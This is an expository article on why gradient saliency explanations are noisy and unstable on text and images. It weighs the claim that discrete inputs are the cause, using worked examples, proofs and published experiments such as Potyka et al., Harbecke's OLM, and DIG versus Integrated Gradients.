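# Why gradient saliency is noisy and unreliable on text and images, and whether discrete inputs are the cause

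## What a gradient explanation measures and how it can fail

A neural network that classifies images or text turns a long list of numbers into a score for each possible answer, without explaining the score. Attribution methods try to explain it by giving every input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its influence on the output. Gradient saliency is among the oldest of these methods and the fastest to compute. It scores each feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, which is how fast the output would change if that feature alone changed slightly. Researchers also call it the vanilla gradient, the sensitivity map or Gradient-scoring. Its scores on text and images have often turned out to be noisy, unstable and open to manipulation, and many researchers stopped trusting it. Researchers disagree about whether the derivative or the kind of data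 causes these problems.

### The derivative as a score

Write S(x) for the network's score for one class, where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input. Gradient saliency gives feature i the number

∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

either with its sign or as an absolute value. A positive sign means that raising the feature a little raises the score.

For a linear model, the gradient gives the exact effect of changing an input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) uses the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10. Each additional dollar in the second investment adds ten dollars to the final capital, however much the investor has already put in.

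Deep networks are not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea to them with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight one near a point. Around a given image I₀ they wrote S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S at I₀. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all of w in a single backward pass, so the method takes little compute. The formula does not specify how near to I₀ an image must be for the approximation to hold. If the closest valid input lies outside that region, a correct derivative can be a poor guide to what the network does on real data.

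### Pixels and words

A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Software commonly divides these by 255, so the network receives values between 0 and 1, and the derivative is measured on that scale. A derivative of 2 means that raising a value by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.02. The smallest change an image file can store is one level out of 255, or about 0.004.

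Each pixel thus has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three in absolute value as the pixel's score and drew the scores as a map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a good reason to drop the sign. A white ball on a dark background produces positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background produces negative ones, though the ball matters equally in both. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset they used. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues also capped the most extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a handful of pixels with very large gradients can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

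Text needs an extra step because we can't differentiate with respect to a word. A language model works with tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Each token can be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The network uses this vector to look up the token's embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Software can differentiate with respect to either vector. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector treats its entries as continuous, although in practice they are only ever 0 or 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) was an early work to use the embedding instead.

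Either way, each word ends up with many derivatives, but a reader wants one score per word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe two ways to get one from the embedding gradient. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives the length of the gradient vector. It is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The dot product of the gradient with the embedding keeps the sign. The two scores can differ greatly. For example, if a word has the two-number embedding (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 1), the norm is √5, about 2.24, while the dot product is 0.5·2 + (−1)·1 = 0. A paper that reports "the gradient" of a word without saying how it was reduced to one score omits a choice that can reverse the paper's result.

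### Three relatives of the plain gradient

*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

For text, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the dot product just described. For images, the multiplication tends to make maps sharper, though Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image and not from the network. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background also always scores zero, however much the network depends on it.

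*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, and the averaging is meant to handle saturation, where a feature matters but the output is locally flat. However, the scores depend on the baseline. For the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives each feature a score of ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 with the baseline (1, 0).

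*SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with fresh random noise ε from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

(1/n) × Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that SmoothGrad worked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little change when averaging over more than 50 noisy copies. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so a SmoothGrad map describes a slightly different function from the model itself. Averaging absolute values, as some implementations do, breaks that connection. Blurring does not change a linear model, and *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) proves that SmoothGrad and the plain gradient coincide on one. Any systematic difference between them on a real network comes from how the network's gradient varies around the input.

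### Changing a feature slightly and removing it

Suppose the investor in the earlier example puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The final capital is 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 dollars. By the gradient, the second investment matters about ten times as much as the first. Yet removing the first would reduce the final capital by 105,000 dollars, and removing the second would reduce it by only 10,000. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures how much an extra dollar in each investment would add, while gradient times input measures how much of the final capital came from each.

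So "what happens if this feature changes a little?" and "what happens if it is removed?" can have opposite answers even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer local attribution and the second global attribution. Occlusion measures removal directly by setting the feature to zero, running the network again and taking the difference in output. They show that this difference equals the feature's value times the average derivative of the output with respect to that feature, as it alone moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input therefore agrees with occlusion when the derivative is constant along the way, but can differ from it when the derivative varies.

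In general, no single map can both depend only on the local linear model and contain enough information to recover the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this by counting. A map over D inputs has D numbers, while a linear model over D inputs has D + 1 parameters because of its constant term. Smoothing does not help either. In a small regression test in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), three features had linear effects, and both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave them scores close to one at every input, regardless of the feature's value or its contribution to that prediction.

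Many tests of attribution methods delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. Gradient saliency can do badly on such a test even when it is right about small changes. The gap between small changes and deletion is wider for words, because a word can only be replaced or deleted, while a pixel can become one level brighter.

### Early results

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined an explanation as the gradient of the predicted class probability. In their most demanding test, they trained a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as inputs. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mainly positive gradients, and all five known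 to counteract them had negative ones. The gradients also reflected the known exception that one of the harmful substructures does not cause mutations when it occurs in steroids.

Those inputs were discrete counts, although the researchers rescaled them before training. Whole-number data did not by themselves make the gradient uninformative. The result is limited evidence about noise, however, because a distribution over thousands of compounds can show the right tendency while individual explanations are erratic. Baehrens and colleagues also noted that their method gives no explanation at the centre of a cluster, where the class probability peaks and the derivative is therefore zero.

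Simonyan and colleagues then computed gradient maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They combined the maps with colour-based segmentation to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, and reached an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winning entry, which unlike theirs was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent. The result shows that the raw gradient held some information about where the object was.

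In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues showed a saliency map for a photograph of a gazelle and called such maps "typically visually noisy", with only a rough match to the regions a person would pick out. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, but conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply under changes to the input too small to see, so its value at any one point means little. The models from that period are now outdated, but the definition has not changed, and Sarpong and Commey give the same formula in 2026.

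### Four separate complaints

Critics have held several things against gradient saliency, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

A saliency map has *visual noise* when high scores fall on pixels that look irrelevant to a person. This is not necessarily an error, because an explanation can be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model does, without being plausible, meaning it looks sensible. If a network relies on scattered pixels, its map should be scattered too. A tidy map can also misrepresent what the model does.

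*Instability* means that two inputs which are nearly the same, and which the network treats nearly the same, receive very different scores. One common measure is the largest change in the scores φ that any input y within a distance r of x can bring about:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a toy function of two inputs whose gradient changes completely after a small shift. At (20, 11.9) the function's value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the value is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1), so a shift of 0.2 has moved all the importance from one feature to the other. Discrete inputs can't be the cause here, because both inputs are continuous. The function is also continuous, but it has kinks, where its slope jumps. Networks built from the popular ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and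 turns negative ones into zero, have kinks too.

*Manipulability* is the extent to which an adversary can change the explanation while leaving the predictions almost unchanged, by altering the input or the model itself. An explanation that is stable under random noise may still change under a deliberate attack, so noise and attacks need separate tests.

The remaining complaint is that scores miss features the model uses or single out features it ignores. This is the most serious complaint for anyone who wants to know what a model is doing, and the hardest to establish, because researchers seldom know independently what a network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms for this reason. They found that they could not tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the altered inputs with any empirical test they could think of.

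### What the discreteness claim predicts

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) argues that gradient saliency is unreliable on text and images because the data are discrete (a word occurs or does not, a pixel has a whole-number value), not because of any inherent limit of the gradient. If so, the failures should appear where inputs are discrete and vanish where inputs are continuous and the model is differentiable. They should also shrink when researchers account for the gaps between valid inputs, for instance by correcting the part of the gradient that refers to impossible inputs. Two networks that read the same pixels face the same gaps, so if one has clean gradients and the other noisy ones, discreteness alone cannot explain the difference.

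## The claim that discrete data are to blame

Potyka and colleagues cite three studies to explain why gradient saliency had lost much of its popularity by the time they wrote. Ghorbani and colleagues altered images slightly so that the explanation changed while the predicted class stayed the same. Heo and colleagues retrained image classifiers, and Wang and colleagues modified text models, so that explanations became misleading while predictions hardly changed. All three studies used images or text, and Potyka and colleagues blame the discreteness of those data, because the tiny change that a derivative describes may lead to an input that can't exist. Harbecke makes a related argument about words.

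Heo and Wang changed the model, not the data, so their results fit the claim less easily than Ghorbani's. Gaps between valid inputs could make such manipulation easier, since a model can behave oddly in a gap without affecting any real prediction, but this needs its own argument. Potyka and colleagues defend in detail only the other half of their position, that the gradient does well on continuous data, using definitions, proofs and experiments.

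### Two definitions of faithfulness

Researchers broadly agree that an explanation should be faithful to the model it explains, but they often leave "faithful" vague. Potyka and colleagues propose two definitions. Here f(x) is the model's output, and sᵢ(x) is the score that an attribution method gives feature i at input x.

*Qualitative faithfulness* requires the sign of the score to be right. If a feature has a positive score, raising it a little should raise the output and lowering it a little should lower the output. A negative score should mean the opposite. In symbols, there must be some distance δ > 0 such that for every step ε between 0 and δ:

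- if sᵢ(x) > 0, then f(x − εeᵢ) < f(x) < f(x + εeᵢ)
- if sᵢ(x) < 0, then f(x − εeᵢ) > f(x) > f(x + εeᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the vector that changes feature i by one unit and leaves the others alone.

*Quantitative faithfulness* also requires the size to be right: the output should change in proportion to the score. For a small change h = (h₁, …, hₙ),

f(x + h) = f(x) + Σᵢ sᵢ(x)hᵢ + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

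The error e(h) must shrink faster than the step h. If it only had to go to zero, any scores would satisfy the definition for a continuous model, because f(x + h) approaches f(x) as h shrinks. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that applies both ideas to another kind of model, makes this point.

### Why the definitions are local

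It would be more useful to have a score that was right about every change, large or small. Potyka and colleagues show with a one-feature example that this is generally impossible. Take the logistic function of x squared:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x²))

| x | Output f(x) | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.562 | −0.246 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.393 |

Raising x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the output from 0.562 to 0.5, while raising it from −0.5 to 1 increases the output to 0.731. No single score, whether positive, negative or zero, can give the correct direction for both changes. The derivative at −0.5 is negative, and its sign is correct for any increase in x of less than 1, because the output doesn't return to 0.562 until x = 0.5. At x = 0 the derivative is zero even though moving x in either direction raises the output, so a zero score doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

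The difficulty disappears when increasing a feature always moves the output in the same direction. In logistic regression, which applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the features, increasing a feature with a positive weight by any amount increases the output.

The same example shows how discreteness could do damage. Suppose x could only take values one unit apart, such as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Raising x from −0.5 to 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, and raising it to 1.5 takes the output to 0.905. The derivative of −0.246 at −0.5 is still correct, but no available increase in x lowers the output. This problem requires both a gap between valid values and a function that bends within the gap. If f were a straight line between neighboring values, the derivative would give the exact effect of a whole step. So discrete inputs such as counts or pixel levels do not make the gradient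 misleading by themselves, and blaming discreteness also assumes that the model bends between valid inputs.

### Why the gradient satisfies both

Potyka and colleagues prove that, for differentiable classifiers over continuous data, every qualitatively faithful method is qualitatively equivalent to gradient saliency. They also prove that a quantitatively faithful method either is equivalent to gradient saliency or uses an inferior approximation of the classifier.

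The gradient is qualitatively faithful by the definition of a derivative. As the change in a feature shrinks, the ratio of the change in output to the change in the feature approaches the derivative. If the derivative is positive, the ratio is also positive for small enough changes, so the output rises and falls with the feature.

If another method is faithful and gives the feature a positive score, small increases in the feature raise the output, so the derivative can't be negative. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to negative scores. Two faithful methods therefore can't give a feature scores with opposite signs.

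They can still differ over zeros, because the definition constrains only positive and negative scores. A method that gives every feature a score of zero on every input counts as qualitatively faithful, though it explains nothing. A less artificial example is the function x³ at x = 0, where the function is increasing, so a positive score is faithful, but the derivative is zero. "Equivalent" therefore has to mean that the signs never conflict, which is weaker than always matching.

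The quantitative result follows from the first-order Taylor expansion. By the definition of differentiability, the error of the gradient's prediction shrinks faster than the step. Any other set of scores adds an error that shrinks only in proportion to the step, so its predictions are less accurate than the gradient's once the step is small enough.

Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the derivative is 2, and compare it with a rival score of 2.5:

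| Step | True change | Gradient's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0201 | 0.0001 | 0.0049 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gradient is 49 times as accurate as the alternative for the smallest step and four times as accurate for the middle one, but it is less accurate for a step of 1. The proof guarantees only that the gradient is more accurate below some step size, which it does not specify. A discrete input has a minimum step size, so the guarantee applies only if that minimum is below the unspecified threshold.

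Another exception is that, with several features, the gradient is not better than a rival method in every direction. If the gradient is (2, 1) and the rival gives (2, 5), the two make identical predictions whenever only the first feature changes. The gradient is strictly better only for changes where the predictions differ, such as a change in the second feature alone.

### The experiments

The theory implies that methods which differ from the gradient should sometimes be unfaithful even when the data are continuous. Potyka and colleagues tested this on four widely known or closely related methods:

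- LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players, and averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the other features.
- SILO uses a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to decide which training examples are similar to the input, then fits a linear model to those examples.
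- MAPLE builds on SILO and adds a step that selects the most relevant features.

The experiments used three tabular data sets and began with logistic regression, because its true feature effects are known. The derivative of the output p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the weights give the sign of each feature's local effect and the ratios between the effects, and an explanation can be compared with them directly. The experiments also tested multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks made of fully connected layers and have no such weights to read off. Popular attribution methods can fail to give faithful explanations even in this favourable setting.

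For SHAP it is easy to see how this happens. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give its formula for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. In the common version of SHAP, a feature's score is its contribution at this input minus its average contribution over the data. When each contribution is a weight times a value, as in the weighted sum inside a logistic regression, the score is

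wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose a feature has weight 2, an average of 5 and a value of 3 for this person. SHAP gives it a score of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, even though raising the feature would raise the sum. The score is correct, because the person's value is pulling the sum below average. But it would be wrong to read −4 as "raising this would lower the result", which is the reading Potyka and colleagues test.

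In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) propose a check similar to the logistic regression test, which is an independent reason to take that test seriously. Their check, called model recovery, is that a method should be able to return the model being explained if that model is simple enough to serve as an explanation. They also object to LIME's use of a simple model with binary inputs to approximate a model with continuous ones, because the two functions have different sets of possible inputs.

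Potyka and colleagues argued for the claim about text and images but did not test it, since none of the experiments used either. They tested whether other methods are unfaithful on continuous data, and a failure of SHAP on a table of continuous measurements does little to explain why a saliency map of a photograph is noisy. A direct test would vary only the discreteness, for example by training the same network on a continuous signal and on a coarsely rounded version of it, then comparing the gradients.

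### Does the gradient win by definition?

To a large extent it does, because both definitions concern what happens when a feature changes slightly, and the derivative measures this. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) makes the same connection, noting that when researchers define faithfulness as matching the model's gradient, computing the gradient can be seen as optimising faithfulness.

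Han and colleagues treat eight attribution methods as ways of fitting a linear model to a complicated one, and find that the methods differ only in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure error. The plain gradient gives the best fit when the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point and error is the mismatch in slopes. SmoothGrad uses the same error measure over a neighbourhood of fixed size. LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way to compute SHAP scores, give the best fit over copies of the input with some features masked, where error is the mismatch in outputs.

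Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the closest available simple model. That distance is zero only if the model is itself simple. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying the neighbourhood. For text, the natural neighbourhood consists of sentences with words deleted or replaced, and there is no particular reason to expect the gradient to be the best fit there.

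*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) judges the gradient more harshly because it defines faithfulness differently. Under one measure it discusses, a gradient explanation is completely faithful only when the model has no curvature, which rules out almost every useful network. Potyka and colleagues require accuracy only in the limit of small steps, where curvature does not reduce accuracy.

All three authors of the 2022 paper later worked on a study that makes the dependence on definitions explicit. Kampik and colleagues examine argumentation graphs, in which statements support or attack one another. Each statement has an initial strength between 0 and 1, and a formula combines these into final strengths. The initial strengths are continuous, so discreteness plays no part. The study compares scores from the gradient, from removing a statement and from Shapley values, under five different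 formulas. Each kind of score satisfies one principle that the others fail:

| Score | Principle that only this score satisfies under all five formulas |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Local faithfulness: the score gives the effect of a small change in strength |
| Removal | Counterfactuality: the score gives the effect of deleting the statement |
| Shapley value | Quantitative contribution existence: the scores add up to the total change in strength |

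Counterfactuality and local faithfulness can conflict, so that no single score satisfies both. In one of the paper's graphs, a statement with initial strength 0.5 affects the conclusion through several routes. Removing the statement raises the conclusion's strength from 0.375 to 0.5, so counterfactuality requires a negative score. But making the statement slightly stronger also raises the conclusion's strength, so local faithfulness rules out a negative score. The removal score is −0.125, the Shapley score is about −0.083 and the gradient is zero.

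Choosing between the gradient and removal also reverses the ranking in a practical example, as it did for the two investments. Kampik and colleagues apply the scores to a small graph for a film's rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, in which the quality of the acting and directing supports the rating and the quality of the writing attacks it. In absolute value, writing has the largest gradient score (−0.21, compared with 0.176 for acting) but the smallest removal score (−0.004, compared with 0.051 for acting).

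Kampik and colleagues also describe a case where the gradient is faithful and still misleading. A conclusion has many equally strong supporters, so its strength is near the maximum and adding or removing one supporter hardly changes it. With ten supporters, the gradient and removal scores are visually indistinguishable from zero, while the Shapley scores are still around 0.05 each. This saturation occurs with continuous inputs and a differentiable formula, the conditions under which the gradient is supposed to work.

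This line of work has developed the definitions but left the claim about text and images unchanged. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), which explains why one argument ends up stronger than another, also finds that gradient scores satisfy local faithfulness but can violate counterfactuality, while removal and Shapley scores can violate local faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

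The theorems are still useful because many people read LIME or SHAP scores as the effect of changing a feature, and the proofs show that this reading is safe only where the scores agree with the gradient. They do not show that the gradient is the right explanation for someone who wants to know what happens when a word is deleted. They also cannot show by themselves that discrete data are to blame, because the gradient would be best by definition on continuous data however noisy its maps were.

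### Should an unstable model have an unstable explanation?

In response to the complaint that gradients change too much between similar inputs, Potyka and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation of an unstable model should also be unstable. If the explanation stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed, it would hide that change from the user, who needs to know about it. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) made the same point a year earlier, and added that an explanation that is identical for every input is perfectly stable but gives no information about the model.

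The reply is sound, but it justifies only as much instability in an explanation as the model itself has. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst error under small changes to the input is at least as large as the difference between the two sensitivities.

A model's predictions can also be stable while its slope is not. Consider

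f(x) = x − 0.001 × sin(510πx)

for x between 0 and 1. The output never differs from x by more than 0.001, so for most purposes this is a straight line with slope 1. But its derivative swings between about −0.6 and 2.6, and completes a full swing every 1/255 of the range. Someone who cares about predictions would call the model stable, and someone who looks at its gradient would call it wildly unstable. Whether the reply of Potyka and colleagues applies depends on which kind of stability we mean.

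The function is also the most convincing example for the discreteness claim if x is a pixel value. At the values an image file can store, such as 0, 1/255 and 2/255, the sine is zero and the output is exactly x. Each extra level of brightness therefore raises the output by 1/255. But the derivative at every one of these values is about −0.6, so the gradient is stable across valid inputs and has the wrong sign.

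If x were continuous, the same derivative would be a faithful explanation, because raising x from 0 to 0.0005 does lower the output, by about 0.0002. But raising x from 0 to 0.01 increases the output by about 0.01. The derivative would correctly describe a ripple too small to matter, but mislead the user about almost every change of practical size.

Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are informative for linear functions because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. If the functions can also have ripples, however small, gradients become completely uninformative, because a change confined to a tiny region around the input can give the function any gradient there without affecting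 its predictions on a finite sample elsewhere. The same holds for all differentiable functions, and even for smooth functions whose gradients have a fixed maximum size. Gradients become informative again if there is also a limit on how fast they can change between inputs.

This is a serious problem for the discreteness claim. Potyka and colleagues require continuous data and a differentiable model, and the gradient satisfies their definitions under those conditions. But without some limit on how quickly the slope changes, the gradient may give no information about any input except the one being explained. The theorem is no reason to prefer the gradient's rivals, since Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The result covers every function in a class, however, and a particular trained network may be much smoother than the worst of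 them. They also show that the gradient is informative if it is known to be stable around the input, and a user could try to check that stability.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) likewise attributes noisy gradients on images to the model, specifically to the sharp transitions in ReLU networks. It also warns that smoothing the explanation makes it less faithful. If sharp transitions are the cause, two networks given the same images should differ in how noisy their gradients are, depending on how sharp their transitions are.

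## Word tokens: the gradient describes inputs that cannot occur

A language model receives discrete tokens, and almost every point between two tokens' embeddings corresponds to no token. The gradient at a word describes what happens when its embedding moves slightly, to one of these points. For this reason, Harbecke argues in the master's thesis *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (University of Potsdam, 2021) that gradient explanations of text have no theoretical justification.

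### Harbecke's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Text inputs form a discrete set. A model has a finite vocabulary and, in practice, a maximum text length. With 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ ways to fill the positions, which is an enormous number but still finite. A finite set of distinct points has a smallest distance between any two of them, so each valid input has a region around it that contains no other.
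2. Every other point in the embedding space has probability zero, because no text maps to it.
3. A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, and any small enough change to a valid input leads to one of these impossible points. The model will never have to make a prediction there, so Harbecke calls its behaviour there "a priori meaningless".

Harbecke allows that a function's behaviour close to an input may indicate its behaviour further away if the function is well regularised, meaning that its training discouraged needless complexity. But users should check whether this holds before they rely on gradients.

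Harbecke does not extend the argument to images. Slightly altered images still make sense, so Harbecke treats their distribution as continuous. Potyka and colleagues count whole-number pixel values as discrete. They are right by Harbecke's own definition, because a fixed grid can hold only finitely many combinations of whole numbers from 0 to 255. All three steps of the argument would then apply to image files too. Harbecke's reason for exempting images is about the size of the gaps between valid inputs, and a one-level change to a pixel is tiny compared with a change of word.

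Harbecke's method, OLM, avoids impossible inputs by using a language model to propose replacements for a word. It runs the classifier on each resulting text and subtracts the weighted average of the outputs from the original output. The difference measures what the word contributes compared with plausible alternatives, rather than the effect of changing it slightly.

### Two separate problems

Harbecke's argument doesn't distinguish between two reasons a derivative can mislead about words. First, no text determines how the model behaves between token embeddings. Second, swapping a word is a large step, and a derivative may predict its effect badly even if the model behaves sensibly everywhere between the two embeddings.

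The second problem is easiest to see with a one-number embedding. Suppose a neutral word has the embedding e = 0, "excellent" has e = 1, and the model's output is

f(e) = tanh(3e)

The function rises steeply from zero and then levels off. Its derivative is 3(1 − tanh²(3e)), which is about 0.03 at e = 1. But replacing "excellent" with the neutral word lowers the output from 0.995 to 0, over 30 times the drop implied by the derivative. At the neutral word, the derivative is 3, which is about three times the actual effect of switching to "excellent". Gradient times input doesn't help, because it gives "excellent" a score of 1 × 0.03 and the neutral word a score of zero.

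This is saturation, and discreteness doesn't cause it. If e were the dose of a drug, which can take any value, the derivative at a dose of 1 would still be 0.03, and stopping the drug would still lower the output by 0.995. But a doctor might also want to know the effect of a slightly higher dose, which the derivative gives correctly. The derivative has no such use for the token "excellent", because a token can't be increased slightly.

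To see the first problem, add a term that is zero at both tokens:

g(e) = tanh(3e) + e(1 − e)

The two models give identical outputs for both words, so they behave identically on any text. Yet the derivative at "excellent" is 0.03 for f and −0.97 for g. Günther and colleagues' result about small ripples relied on a similar freedom to vary the derivative, but with the function fixed only on a finite sample of inputs. Here the derivative can have either sign even though the function is fixed on every input that can occur, so this problem does depend on discreteness.

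Integrated Gradients solves the saturation problem in this example. Because of completeness, it gives "excellent" a score of 0.995 for both models when the baseline is e = 0. With two or more words, however, completeness fixes only the total, and the model's behaviour at impossible inputs can change each word's share. Take two words with embeddings a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the model

h(a, b) = a + b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − 2b)

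For all four possible inputs, the last term is zero and the output is a + b, so the obvious score for each word at (1, 1) is 1. But Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives the first word 2 and the second word 0, because it averages derivatives along the diagonal between these two points, where neither word is a real token.

### Keeping the path close to real words

For text, the baseline in integrated gradients is usually the padding token that fills unused positions. Points on the straight line from its embedding to a word's embedding can be far from any word the model was trained on. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) introduces a method, DIG, that tries to reduce this problem by bending the path so that it passes closer to words.

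The method builds the path backwards from the word. It searches the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an *anchor*, then adjusts the anchor so that every coordinate lies between those of the word and the baseline. It replaces any coordinate outside that range with the word's coordinate moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline, where m is the number of steps. Suppose the word is (0.8, 0.4), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.6, 0.5) and m = 10. The anchor's first coordinate is between 0 and 0.8, so it stays. Its second is above 0.4, so it becomes 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, and the path goes through (0.6, 0.36). The search then starts again from the anchor.

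There are two ways to choose the anchor. GREEDY takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, measured by distance. MAXCOUNT takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already between the word and the baseline.

Sanyal and Ren tested both on three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three collections of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), each labelled positive or negative. They used three deletion measures:

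- *Log-odds* is the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after masking the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores. More negative is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing those words. Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the average fall after keeping only those words. Lower is better.

On log-odds, the better version of DIG beat Integrated Gradients and three other methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and data. For DistilBERT on SST2, log-odds improved from −0.950 with Integrated Gradients to −1.259 with DIG's MAXCOUNT version. The average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227, so the path was closer to real words but still mostly between them. DIG's advantage was less consistent on the other measures, and for BERT another method had better sufficiency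 on all three data sets. People shown 50 highlighted sentences from each of two data sets also ranked DIG's explanations above Integrated Gradients', but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

It is less clear that closeness to real words caused the improvement. The correlation between distance and log-odds averaged 0.32, ranging from 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST2 to −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDB. There, DIG's path was much closer to real words than the straight line, but its scores were worse. Each correlation covers only three methods, because the others have no path, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

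Sanyal and Ren also tried choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB with DistilBERT, this improved log-odds from −0.446 to −0.834, about nine-tenths of the improvement from the best version of DIG. They conclude that being near any word helps. The result could also mean that bending the path helps for some other reason.

### The baseline mattered more than the path

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison with two different baselines. One was the padding token. The other was the mask token, which replaces missing words when models like BERT learn to fill in gaps. These are the log-odds on SST2:

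| Model | Straight path, padding | DIG, padding | Straight path, mask | DIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.954 | −1.222 | −1.96 | −1.69 |
| RoBERTa | −0.726 | −0.812 | −1.44 | −0.824 |
| BERT | −0.658 | −0.879 | −0.981 | −0.777 |

DIG again beat the straight path in eight of nine combinations with the padding baseline, but it lost in all nine with the mask baseline, even though its path is designed to avoid points that match no word and the straight path passes through them. Enguehard concludes that this seems to undermine the idea that the discreteness of the embedding space is an important factor in explaining language models.

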